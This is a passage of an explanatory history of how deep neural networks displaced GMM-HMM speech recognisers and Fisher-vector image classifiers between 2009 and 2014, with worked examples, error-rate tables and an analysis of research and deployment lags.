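# How fast deep learning replaced older methods in speech, vision, translation and games

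## What was replaced, and how to date a replacement

Between about 2010 and 2020, deep neural networks replaced long-established methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation and game playing. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers had known the main training procedure since the 1980s, and banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but around 2010 the networks began to beat the best rival systems on tasks that whole research fields cared about. Researchers and companies then switched, within months in some fields and over several years in others. Those delays may help show how fast a general method spreads once the computing power, data and ideas it needs exist.

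### The older methods

The methods that most researchers and products used before deep learning differed from field to field but had a similar design. Experts decided what a system should measure in the raw input, and a fairly simple statistical model or a search procedure then worked on those measurements. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write in a *Nature* review that, for decades, engineers needed detailed knowledge of a field to turn pixels or sound waves into useful numbers, called features. A classifier then sorted the input by its features, often by comparing a weighted sum of them with a threshold.

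There was a good reason for this division of labour. Two photographs of a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog) in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a Samoyed and one of a white wolf in the same pose. No weighted sum of raw pixels can reliably separate the two animals, so people had to design features that ignore pose and lighting but keep the difference between dog and wolf.

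Before deep learning, the standard method in speech recognition was the GMM-HMM. Gaussian mixture models scored how well a slice of sound fitted each possible speech sound, and a hidden Markov model tracked the order of the sounds. Chess programs combined tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game, with an evaluation function that estimates who is winning. Translation fits the pattern least well, because phrase-based systems joined translated word sequences from a table that the computer had learned from parallel texts. Experts contributed more through the design of the components and how they fitted together.

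In speech and translation, deep learning replaced statistical methods rather than hand-written rules. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes an earlier shift at IBM in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's speech group dropped linguists' rules in favour of word statistics. The group took many of those statistics from 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By about 1992 statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing. The neural networks of the 2010s therefore had to beat methods that already learned from data and had been refined for decades.

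### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero, and sends the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score for each category. The weights are random before training, so the scores are useless.

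Training repeats one cycle many times. The computer runs a few labelled examples through the network and measures the error, the distance between the scores it got and the scores it should have got. Next it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

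new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a single unit has no non-linear function and only one weight, 0.5. Its input is 2, so it produces 1, but its output should be 3. If the error is half the squared difference, the error is 2 and the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 0.72.

Real networks have millions of weights, most of them in middle layers where nobody knows what the right output would be. Backpropagation handles this with the chain rule from calculus. The computer starts from the error at the last layer and works backwards, computing each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. After training, researchers test the network on examples it was not trained on. Nobody has to design the features. In image networks, LeCun and colleagues write, the first layer typically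 learns to detect edges, the next one simple arrangements of edges, and later layers parts of objects.

### What graphics cards changed

Most of the arithmetic in this cycle is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a computer can do many of those multiplications at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) does calculations largely one after another. A graphics processor (GPU), which manufacturers developed to draw many parts of a video-game screen at once, has hundreds of small cores. Programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything else had to recast the problem as drawing operations until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

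Two early experiments used the same consumer card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found it 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. Training a four-layer network with 100 million adjustable weights took about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier networks they list for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent 99.5% of that time moving data in and out of its memory, so they had to reorganise the training to keep the weights on the card throughout. On a network design that needed many small multiplications, the card was only about ten times faster than the CPU.

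A year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain networks on the same model of card with ordinary backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals; the previous record was 39. The method is more telling than the slim margin, because the earlier record-holders had used more complicated methods, while Cireşan and colleagues had mainly added size, distorted copies of the training images and a card that ran the core routines 40 times faster. Their largest network trained for 114.5 hours, which would have been roughly six months at a fortieth of the speed.

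### Why neural networks were a minority method

Neural networks had already had one period of success. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which several groups had discovered independently, and in 1996 NCR built a digit-reading network from Bell Labs into its commercial cheque-reading machines. But according to LeCun and colleagues, most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s, and the vision and speech communities ignored them. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes an AI course at Princeton in 2008 that left the writer thinking neural networks had become "a backwater". Many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap and rest on more elegant mathematics.

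Part of the trouble was that researchers commonly expected the small downhill steps of training to end in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. LeCun and colleagues say that this is rarely a problem for large networks. A real difficulty was that the gradient tends to shrink as it passes back through many layers, so the early layers hardly learn.

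Results also gave speech researchers little reason to persist with neural networks. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, write that the networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s could not significantly outperform the GMM-HMM. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton are more favourable in *Deep Learning for AI*, writing that Tony Robinson and Nelson Morgan's group had already made neural networks competitive with special hardware and what they call heroic efforts. The two accounts, both co-written by Hinton, are compatible, and a method that needed special hardware just to match the GMM-HMM was a poor reason to rebuild a working recogniser.

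Long training times kept researchers from properly testing the pessimism about deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks really failed under plain backpropagation or only needed more training time, and observed that finding out might take weeks or months on a standard computer. The consensus of the 2000s therefore rested largely on small networks. It was reasonable given the evidence then available, but it turned out to be wrong about large networks.

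Interest in neural networks began to return around 2006, when researchers brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research introduced pre-training. In this procedure, each layer first learns to reconstruct its own input without labels, which gives later training a sensible starting point. Researchers later found that they could skip pre-training if they had plenty of labelled data and chose the scale of the random starting weights carefully.

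### Overhang and its three stocks

Writers on AI forecasting call unused resources of this kind "overhang", but they disagree on what the word means. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), use "computing overhang" for the cheap computing power that would already be available if the software for human-level AI arrived late. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines the word by how quickly leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports no consensus and advises people to avoid the term or define it every time.

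For the 2010s, an overhang is better defined more broadly, as a stock of inputs (computing power, data, ideas) that existing methods leave unused and that a new or resumed method could use at once. The definition includes resumed methods because much of deep learning was a return to an old method. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* covers pauses with outside causes, such as regulation or war, and treats a technical stall followed by a new paradigm as a separate matter. Neural networks were stalled in 2000 because they did not work well enough, not because of a ban, so drawing policy lessons about a legal pause from their history requires at least one further step.

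The three inputs need separate treatment. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, similarly separates the difficulty of improving an AI system's algorithms, content and hardware. For each input, the test is whether it was available but unused before the new method arrived.

**Computing power.** The GTX 280 passes the test, since it was on sale for games. But chips already on sale are different from later improvements. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade. A network trained in 2016 may have depended on chips that nobody could have bought in 2010, and those chips were never part of an overhang.

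**Labelled data.** ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, came out in 2009 but was largely unused until a neural network won the contest based on it three years later. No such collection existed in the early 1990s, and Understanding AI points out that even a supercomputer would not have helped then, because collecting enough images would have been hugely expensive. Computing power can partly make up for scarce data. Cireşan and colleagues distorted their 60,000 training digits afresh in every round, so the network was rarely trained on the same image twice.

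**Known but unused ideas.** MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 26 years between Hinton's 1986 work on backpropagation and the computing power needed to make it work well. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image, are nearly as old. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, differed little in basic design from a convolutional network that Yann LeCun described in 1998, but it had 60 million weights instead of 60,000. Some of the ideas did arrive late. Bengio and colleagues recall the surprise that units which turn negative totals into zero made deep networks easy to train without pre-training, though this idea was only partly new because neuroscientists had long discussed such units.

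A stock also shrinks as it is used. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* calls hardware and content overhangs "one-off events". Whether the switches of the 2010s were an overhang spreading through its applications is discussed after the cases.

### Four dates and three lags

Four dates mark a replacement:

- The **first competitive result** is the first published neural result that matches or beats a strong incumbent system on a task the field takes seriously.
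- The **first contest win** is the first time a neural system comes top in a public competition.
- The **first large deployment** is the date when a large public service starts to run on the neural method.
- **Majority use** is the point at which most of the field has switched. Researchers and firms switch at different times, so it needs two readings, one from the entries in the field's main contest and one from the major rival products.

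The research lag runs from the first competitive result until most entries in the main contest are neural. The deployment lag runs from the same result to the first large deployment. The follower lag runs from that deployment until most major rival products have switched.

How long a replacement seems to take depends heavily on the chosen start date, as an invented case shows. Suppose a laboratory's neural network matches the older method of birdsong recognition on a small set of recordings in March 2010, and on a large, realistic set in September 2011. A neural system wins the annual contest in October 2012, and a popular phone app adopts the method in March 2013. Most contest entries are neural by October 2014, and most rival apps are by March 2016.

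| Starting date | Time to most contest entries | Time to first large deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Small test, March 2010 | 55 months | 36 months |
| Realistic test, September 2011 | 37 months | 18 months |
| Contest win, October 2012 | 24 months | 5 months |

The same events give a deployment time of three years or five months, according to which start is used. Under the definitions above, the contest win does not count as a start, although popular histories often begin there. The choice between the other two rows depends on whether birdsong researchers took the small test seriously, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The follower lag is 36 months in every row because it starts at the deployment. The end of the lag is also uncertain, because the contest was held only once a year and neural systems could have become the majority at almost any time in the twelve months before October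 2014.

Popular accounts usually date deep learning's takeover from 2012, the year of AlexNet, a convention that fits vision better than speech. Bengio and colleagues date the first speech result that slightly beat the best existing system to 2009, and a similar success on large vocabularies to 2010. Jürgen Schmidhuber disputes the 2012 date even for vision, objecting in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that convolutional networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. He is an interested party, as a co-author of Cireşan's, but his objection to the date does not depend on his standing. Google had a neural version of Android voice search in production by 2012, so the deployment lag for speech is about three years if counted from 2009, but about zero if counted from 2012.

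## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2015

Between the laboratory success of 2009 and the Android recogniser of 2012, speech researchers tried deep networks on increasingly difficult tasks. In the main tests they replaced one component of the GMM-HMM and kept the others. That component's role determined how much they gained and how soon companies could use the result.

### How a GMM-HMM recogniser works

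A recogniser first cuts the recording into 10-millisecond frames and measures the frequencies in each one, as Sak, Senior and colleagues explain in *Google voice search* (2015). A typical system in 2011 reduced each frame to 39 numbers.

The hidden Markov model treats every speech sound as a short chain of states, usually three, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At each frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so the same chain can fit both slow and quick pronunciations of a vowel. The states are "hidden" because the computer observes only the sound. A sound also varies with its neighbours, so the "a" in "cat" differs from the "a" in "man". Designers therefore gave each sound a separate chain for every pair of neighbours it could have, then pooled states that were nearly alike. This left thousands of pooled states, which speech researchers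 call senones.

The acoustic model scores how well a frame fits each state. A Gaussian mixture does this by adding up bell-shaped curves:

p(o | s) = c₁ N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + c₂ N(o; μ₂, σ₂²) + … + c_M N(o; μ_M, σ_M²)

Here o is the frame, s is the state, each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ², and the weights c add up to one. The 2011 system had 9,304 states with 40 curves each. Each curve had 39 centres, 39 spreads and a weight, making 29.4 million adjustable numbers in total.

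The last component, the decoder, searches for the word sequence W that maximises

p(sound | W) × P(W)

A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds of each word, and the first factor combines the frame scores along the best path through the states that match those sounds. The second factor comes from a language model, which estimates from text how likely the words are in that order. "Grey day" and "grade A" get almost the same acoustic score, so the choice between them depends on the language model.

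Transcripts of training recordings give the words but not the state behind each frame. The training procedure, expectation-maximisation, therefore alternates between estimating which states produced which frames and refitting the curves to that estimate. Researchers later added discriminative training, which adjusts the curves so that the correct transcript scores higher than wrong ones. Dong Yu of Microsoft Research said in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) that neural networks had lost to the GMM-HMM on large vocabularies after discriminative training was introduced.

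Gaussian mixtures still had weaknesses. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, compares modelling speech to describing points close to the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model needs only a few numbers to do this, but bell curves need a great many. A mixture also assumes that a single curve produced each frame, so it is poor at representing two things happening in the sound at once. Because the usual curves require largely uncorrelated inputs, a mixture gains little from neighbouring frames.

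### Replacing one component

In the hybrid design a neural network takes over the scoring. It typically receives 11 frames, the current one and five on either side, and produces a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse quantity, the likelihood of the sound given the state, so the program divides by how common each state is in the training data:

p(o | s) = constant × P(s | o) / P(s)

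Suppose the network gives a frame a 30% chance of being silence and a 10% chance of being the start of a "v". If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the start of "v" only 0.1%, dividing each chance by the label's share of frames gives scores of 1.5 for silence and 100 for "v", so "v" fits much better. The constant is the same for every state, so it does not affect the choice. Hinton and colleagues report that the division makes little difference on some tasks but can matter where one label, such as silence, is very common.

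When a neural network takes over the scoring, the later steps of a speech recogniser can stay the same. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Audio Indexing of Real-Life Data* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft system in which the network took its states and their arrangement entirely from an existing GMM-HMM. The GMM-HMM also produced the training labels by using each recording and its transcript to find the most probable state for each frame. A company with a working recogniser therefore already had the labels, the dictionary, the language model and the search program. On Microsoft's voice-search data, networks made fewer errors when the recogniser that labelled their training frames was more accurate.

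The hybrid dates from around 1990. Yu, Seide and Li, who ran the most influential of the Microsoft tests, describe their version as a combination of that hybrid, the context-dependent states of ordinary recognisers, and the layer-by-layer pre-training of 2006. Earlier hybrids had usually predicted a few dozen context-free sounds, because researchers assumed that a network could not handle thousands of states accurately. In 2010 Yu and his colleagues tried predicting thousands of states and found that it worked very well. Replacing a single part took little engineering effort, which may be one reason some fields changed faster than others, but it required a lot of computing time.

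### From read sentences to phone calls

The first test used TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences on which researchers measure errors in individual speech sounds. At a workshop in December 2009, the Toronto group presented networks with up to eight hidden layers and a few thousand units in each. Deng and colleagues call the results only slightly better than those of the best single system of the time, a specialised model of how speech sounds flow into one another. Microsoft's researchers were interested because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network had strengths the other lacked.

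Results on TIMIT were weak evidence for replacing a commercial recogniser. The published six-layer network got 22.4% of the sounds wrong, while a conventional GMM-HMM using the best techniques from large-vocabulary work got 21.7% wrong at about the same time. A network with eight layers and less-processed input got 20.7% wrong. Hinton and colleagues note that improvements on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and uncontrolled recordings. TIMIT was useful mainly because it was small enough for the researchers to try many designs. They found that accuracy depended little on the exact number of layers and units, so they could take a design that worked on TIMIT and use it for tasks that required too much computation for much experimentation.

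George Dahl, a Toronto student, took that method to Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. The team trained a network with five hidden layers on 24 hours of queries to Bing's mobile voice search, which included music, side conversations and sloppy pronunciation. The network transcribed 69.6% of test sentences without error, against 63.8% for a strong GMM-HMM, so it produced 16% fewer sentences with errors. When the team doubled the labelled training data to 48 hours, accuracy rose to 71.7%.

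Frank Seide of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory heard Yu present this work in October 2010 and joined him to try the design on Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each on 309 hours of data. The word error rate on the main test fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Seide told Chang that he had hoped for a relative gain of 16 to 20%, and that he impatiently tested each new version as the results improved over about 20 days of training.

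A system using the older method, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, had a word error rate of 18.6% on the same test set. It also adapted to each speaker, made several passes over the recordings and combined the outputs of several recognisers. The network did as well in a single pass, with a sixth of the data and without speaker adaptation or combined outputs.

Seide and his colleagues also built up the network in stages, which shows where the gain came from. All figures below are word error rates on that test set.

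| Version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| GMM-HMM, 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, current frame only | 29.4% |
| The same with five neighbouring frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, about as many weights | 19.6% |
| Frames relabelled with the network's own help | 18.6% |
| Two-thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

A shallow network performed worse than the Gaussian mixtures then in use, even with 43.6 million weights and thousands of output states. Adding neighbouring frames to its input made it slightly better than the mixtures, but the largest improvement came from arranging a similar number of weights in seven layers instead of one. A laboratory that had tried only shallow networks would have had fair reason to keep using Gaussian mixtures.

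Networks also kept their lead when they had as much training data as the best older systems. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of system on 2,000 hours of speech, and the network's word error rate was 15.6%, compared with 20.5% for the older system. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) reports that the cumulative reduction in word error rate on Switchboard had passed 40% by late 2013.

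### Google's results and the smaller gains

Google tested a neural network with four hidden layers on Voice Input, its service for transcribing spoken searches, messages and emails on phones. The network trained for little more than one pass through 5,870 hours of speech labelled by the existing recogniser. On recordings from the live service, its word error rate was 12.3%. The best GMM-HMM, trained on far more speech, had a rate of 16.0%, so the network made 23% fewer errors. Combining the two systems lowered the rate to 11.8%.

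Two other tasks gave less impressive results.

| Task | Training data for the network | GMM-HMM error | Network error | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | about a third |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

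The strength of the older systems is a more likely reason for the pattern than the amount of training data, since the YouTube network had more than four times as much data as the Switchboard one. The GMM-HMMs for YouTube and broadcast news adapted to individual speakers, but the 27.4% and 16.0% systems did not. Deng and colleagues later observed that speaker adaptation adds surprisingly little to a deep network, probably because its lower layers already remove much of the difference between voices. Engineers might therefore have achieved part of the large Switchboard gain by adding speaker adaptation to the GMM-HMM, which would have required extra processing.

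IBM's work on broadcast news also showed that a company could benefit from deep networks without dropping its Gaussian mixtures. Researchers there used a deep network to produce better features and fed these to an otherwise standard GMM-HMM, which again gave an error rate of 17.5%. With 430 hours of training data, the same arrangement had an error rate of 15.5%, only slightly better than the existing system's 16.0%.

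The benchmark recordings are cleaner than the audio that customers submit, so Microsoft also tested the network on 54 hours of video, including legislative hearings in several US states, popular science talks and demonstrations of open-heart surgery. The company had no training recordings of this kind and used the telephone-speech network unchanged. Li and colleagues found that error rates were roughly twice as high as on Switchboard, but the network again made about a quarter fewer errors than a speaker-independent GMM-HMM, and 18% fewer than a speaker-adapted one.

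### Pre-training proved optional

All the early successes started with pre-training. The Toronto recipe used a restricted Boltzmann machine for it, a two-layer model with visible units v for the input and hidden units h for the features. The computer feeds in a training example, sets the hidden units according to it, and reconstructs the input from the hidden units alone. It then sets the hidden units again from the reconstruction and changes each weight by

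Δw = ε (⟨v h⟩ on the data − ⟨v h⟩ on the reconstruction)

where ε is a small step size and ⟨v h⟩ measures how often the two connected units are active together. The rule strengthens patterns that occur in real speech and weakens those that occur only in the model's reconstructions. When one layer has finished, its hidden units supply the input for training the next. At the end the researchers add an output layer and train the whole stack with ordinary backpropagation.

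This procedure brought researchers back to deep networks, but the measured gains were modest. On TIMIT it lowered the error of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard it improved results by less than one percentage point, and by even less with five or more hidden layers. On the Bing data, adding unlabelled speech raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of labelled speech raised it to 71.7%.

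Researchers then found simpler ways to achieve the same result. One was to train a network with one hidden layer, insert a second, train again and so on. Another was to start from carefully scaled random weights, which by 2013 Deng and colleagues considered enough for very large labelled datasets. Hinton and colleagues were slightly more cautious in 2012, writing that pre-training still improved test results, sometimes significantly, and would probably help most in languages with few transcribed recordings.

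It took a few years to establish this because training was so slow. Deng and colleagues admit that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses" and that even with GPUs nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts mattered. Pre-training, the newest idea in the recipe, turned out to be the most dispensable. Backpropagation, the hybrid design and context-dependent states were all older, so on large tasks the missing inputs were mainly fast chips, plentiful transcribed speech and the willingness to try a bigger network.

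### The cost of running the network

A network that is accurate in the laboratory can still be too slow for a phone service. Programmers had spent years finding shortcuts for Gaussian mixtures, such as evaluating only the curves likely to matter for a given frame, but a deep network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. A network with 45 million weights, processing 100 frames a second, does about 4.5 billion multiplications for each second of speech.

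Hinton and colleagues report a system that at first took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, so it fell further behind the longer a user talked. To speed it up, they stored each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. Eight bits allow only 256 different values, but if the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding shifts each one by at most about 0.004, and many of these errors cancel out over thousands of additions. Ordinary processors have instructions that handle a batch of small whole numbers at once, and using them cut the time to 210 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. A GPU cut it to 66 milliseconds, but the 8-bit version ran on the kind of processor that companies already had in their servers.

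Microsoft also planned to run its network on ordinary processors and found other ways to reduce computation. More than half of the network's weights were in the output layer, but the decoder needed scores for only about 30% of the states at any moment, so the program calculated just those. A version with 60% fewer weights ran a third faster and made about 5% more errors. Recognition with the full network still took almost 33 milliseconds for each 10-millisecond frame, including the decoder's search. That would have been too slow for voice search, but Microsoft's first product was a service that indexed queued recordings, so nobody was waiting for an immediate answer.

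Training was harder to speed up. Engineers could easily divide the training of a Gaussian mixture among the machines of a cluster, but in 2012 the best way to train a deep network was to use a single GPU, so a company's thousands of idle processors were not much use without a system for dividing the work. Microsoft took 59 days to train a network on 2,000 hours of speech. That was too long to try out many network sizes, so the team guessed the right size from smaller experiments. Google's DistBelief system divided the work by running many copies of a network on different parts of the data, with each copy updating a shared set of weights. The copies often used slightly outdated weights, but training still worked.

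### From laboratory to phone

By its own account, Microsoft was the first company to put a deep network in a commercial speech product. Knies (2012) announced the update to its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes the speech in recordings searchable, on 14 June 2012 in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*. He reported that the new system reduced errors by 10 to 20% and processing time by about 30% compared with the best GMM systems, which had to process each file several times to adapt to the speaker. The specialist service was for organisations with archives of recordings, so it does not count as a large public deployment.

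On 6 August 2012, Google's Vanhoucke (2012) told users of Jelly Bean, the newest version of Android, in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that they were probably already talking to a neural network. He put the error reduction at over 20%. Google's researchers were not due to present the work at a conference until September, so the public could use the recogniser before most speech researchers had seen the paper.

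Microsoft took longer than Google to change its own voice search, even though its researchers had obtained their first large-vocabulary result on data from that service. The Bing speech team announced the new recogniser for Windows Phones in the United States on 17 June 2013, according to Microsoft's *Say what! Speech recognition gets faster, more accurate on Windows Phone* (2013). The team had worked on it with Microsoft Research for about a year, and it responded twice as fast as the old one, with a 15% lower word error rate. The announcement came about 32 months after Yu had presented the research in Beijing. Google had put a network into its phones ten months before Microsoft's announcement, so the delay at Microsoft had more to do with the company than with the method.

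The journalist Steven Levy reported in 2016 that Apple had moved Siri's speech recogniser to neural networks on 30 July 2014 for American users and on 15 August for the rest of the world. Apple had not announced the change, but Levy had interviewed company executives who were in a position to know. MacDailyNews' *An exclusive inside look at how artificial intelligence and machine learning work* (2016), 9to5Mac and Business Insider's *Apple completely changed how Siri works and almost nobody noticed* repeat the account, but each relies on Levy's article and so does not independently confirm it. Apple kept some of the earlier techniques, including hidden Markov models.

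Reports from the weeks before the change fit his date. AppleInsider's *Apple reportedly putting together team of speech recognition experts* quotes Microsoft's Peter Lee saying that "all of the major players" had switched except Siri. On 1 July 2014, Engadget's *Siri may soon get a whole lot smarter* reported that Apple had hired speech researchers from Nuance and, a year earlier, Alex Acero from Microsoft. Acero had helped develop the method and co-wrote the Bing voice-search paper with three others, so Apple gained some of its knowledge of the method by hiring him.

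Baidu's date is less certain. In slides for a conference lecture, Deng (2016) dates deployment across the speech industry to between 2012 and 2014. That range probably covers Baidu, but the slides do not distinguish between companies. Lee's remark is no more specific, because he did not name the major players he meant.

By then Google was replacing its first neural design. In September 2015 Sak and colleagues announced an acoustic model based on recurrent networks, which pass information from one moment to the next and so can use what came earlier in a word. They trained it with connectionist temporal classification, a method that rewards the right sequence of sounds without requiring a prediction for each frame. At first the model used later audio to improve its accuracy, which delayed its output by about 300 milliseconds, so the team trained it to respond sooner. The finished version was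 more accurate in noise and needed much less computation. Google used it for voice searches on Android and iPhones and for dictation on Android.

### The three lags

The deployment lag, measured to Google's announcement in August 2012, depends on which of three results marks the start. It is 32 months from the TIMIT workshop in December 2009, 22 months from the Bing voice-search result, which Microsoft's researchers had by October 2010, and 12 months from the Switchboard paper of August 2011. The Bing result fits the definition best because the network clearly beat a strong incumbent on speech from a real service, whereas speech researchers regarded TIMIT as a place to try out ideas. Anyone who gives more weight to a public benchmark that other laboratories could check will prefer to start from Switchboard.

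The research lag is harder to measure because laboratories reported results on shared test sets rather than in a single annual contest whose entries could be counted. Deng's slides put the switch between 2012 and 2014 for university laboratories, US military research programmes and industry. If most of these groups had switched by the middle of that period, the research lag was about two and a half years from the Bing result, give or take at least a year.

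Two statements from people at Microsoft help estimate the follower lag. In June 2013 Yu said that most industrial recognisers already used deep networks, as quoted in Knies's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*. If he was right, the lag after Google's announcement was at most ten months. Yu had helped to invent the method and gave no list of companies, so his estimate may be early. Lee's statement a year later is less doubtful and sets an upper limit of about 23 months. Siri, by Lee's count the last major system without deep networks, adopted them within weeks.

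## The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2014

Unlike speech recognition, image recognition had an annual contest whose organisers published the teams, their scores and short descriptions of their methods. Those lists make it possible to count how many entrants used neural networks each year and to check which of them had switched from other methods.

### The classification task

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010 and used part of the ImageNet collection. In its main task, teams received 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "red fox", "hook" or "restaurant". Under the rules ImageNet (2012) published, they also received 50,000 labelled photographs for checking their programs, and then had to label 100,000 new ones whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

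A program could give each photograph five labels, and its answer counted as an error only if none of them was correct. The organisers allowed five because a photograph often showed several things but had only one official label, so a program should not be penalised for also naming the table under a coffee mug. Five random guesses among the 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, compares it with the earlier PASCAL VOC contest. In 2010, PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while the ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images. The organisers also tried the task on two people. One practised on 500 photographs and then got 5.1% of a test sample wrong, while the other practised on 100 and got 12.0% wrong. Dogs were particularly difficult because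 the categories included more than 120 kinds.

### How the Fisher vector pipeline worked

The best systems before 2012 turned each photograph into a very long list of numbers and passed it to a linear classifier. By 2012 the list was usually a Fisher vector. The Oxford team described its version step by step on the results page of ImageNet (2012).

The program first took small patches all over the photograph, at several sizes, and measured each one in two ways. A descriptor called SIFT recorded the directions in which brightness changed within the patch, and a second recorded its colours. People had designed both by hand.

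A photograph yields a great many patches, but a linear classifier needs a list of fixed length. The team therefore fitted a mixture of 1,024 Gaussians to the measurements, using the same bell-shaped curves that scored sounds in a GMM-HMM. Each curve stands for a common type of patch, and the Fisher vector records how the patches in one photograph differ from those types. Leaving out some scaling factors, the program calculates two numbers for each measurement x and each curve with centre μ and spread σ:

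shift = average of (x − μ) / σ

change in spread = average of (x − μ)² / σ² − 1

Suppose a curve has centre 5 and spread 2, and three patches that belong to it measure 6, 7 and 8. They lie 0.5, 1 and 1.5 spreads above the centre, so the shift is their average, 1. The change in spread is the average of their squares minus 1, which is (0.25 + 1 + 2.25) / 3 − 1, or about 0.17. A patch that lies between two curves counts partly towards each. Oxford's program repeated this for every measurement and every curve, which gave about 135,000 numbers for SIFT and the same number for colour.

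Finally, 1,000 support vector machines, one per category, each computed a weighted sum of the whole list. The five categories with the highest sums became the five guesses. At four bytes per number, the lists for all the training photographs would have filled about 1.3 terabytes, so the team compressed them by replacing short stretches of each list with the closest match from a small codebook.

Labels affected only this last step in the basic system. If SIFT discarded a detail that would have distinguished two breeds of dog, more labelled data could not recover it. The older method still improved when it used more numbers to describe each photograph. Xerox's research centre and the French institute INRIA entered one system with 64,000 numbers per photograph and another with about a million. The error was 33.4% for the smaller system and 27.1% for the larger.

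Fisher vectors had also spread quickly. The 2010 winner, a system from NEC and the University of Illinois, coded the patches in other ways and had an error of 28.2% (ImageNet, 2010). Xerox, the only team using Fisher vectors, came second with 33.6%. Xerox won in 2011 with an error of 25.8% (ImageNet, 2011), and in 2012 every team without a neural network used Fisher vectors or built on Xerox's system. Contestants were therefore already used to copying a winner's method within a year or so when a neural network first won.

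### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 contest as "SuperVision". Their network, later known as AlexNet, took the pixels' red, green and blue values as input and used no hand-designed descriptors. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

A simple convolutional filter for vertical edges might cover three pixels by three, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and 3 if the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1). The layer uses the same nine weights at every position in the image, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 200 by 200 image would need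 40,000. AlexNet's later layers applied their learned filters to the results of earlier ones.

After some of the convolutional layers came max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. A dog's ear that moves by a pixel or two then produces nearly the same result. The fully connected layers combined the responses from the whole image, and the last of them produced one score z for each category. A function called softmax turned the scores into probabilities:

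p(category i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

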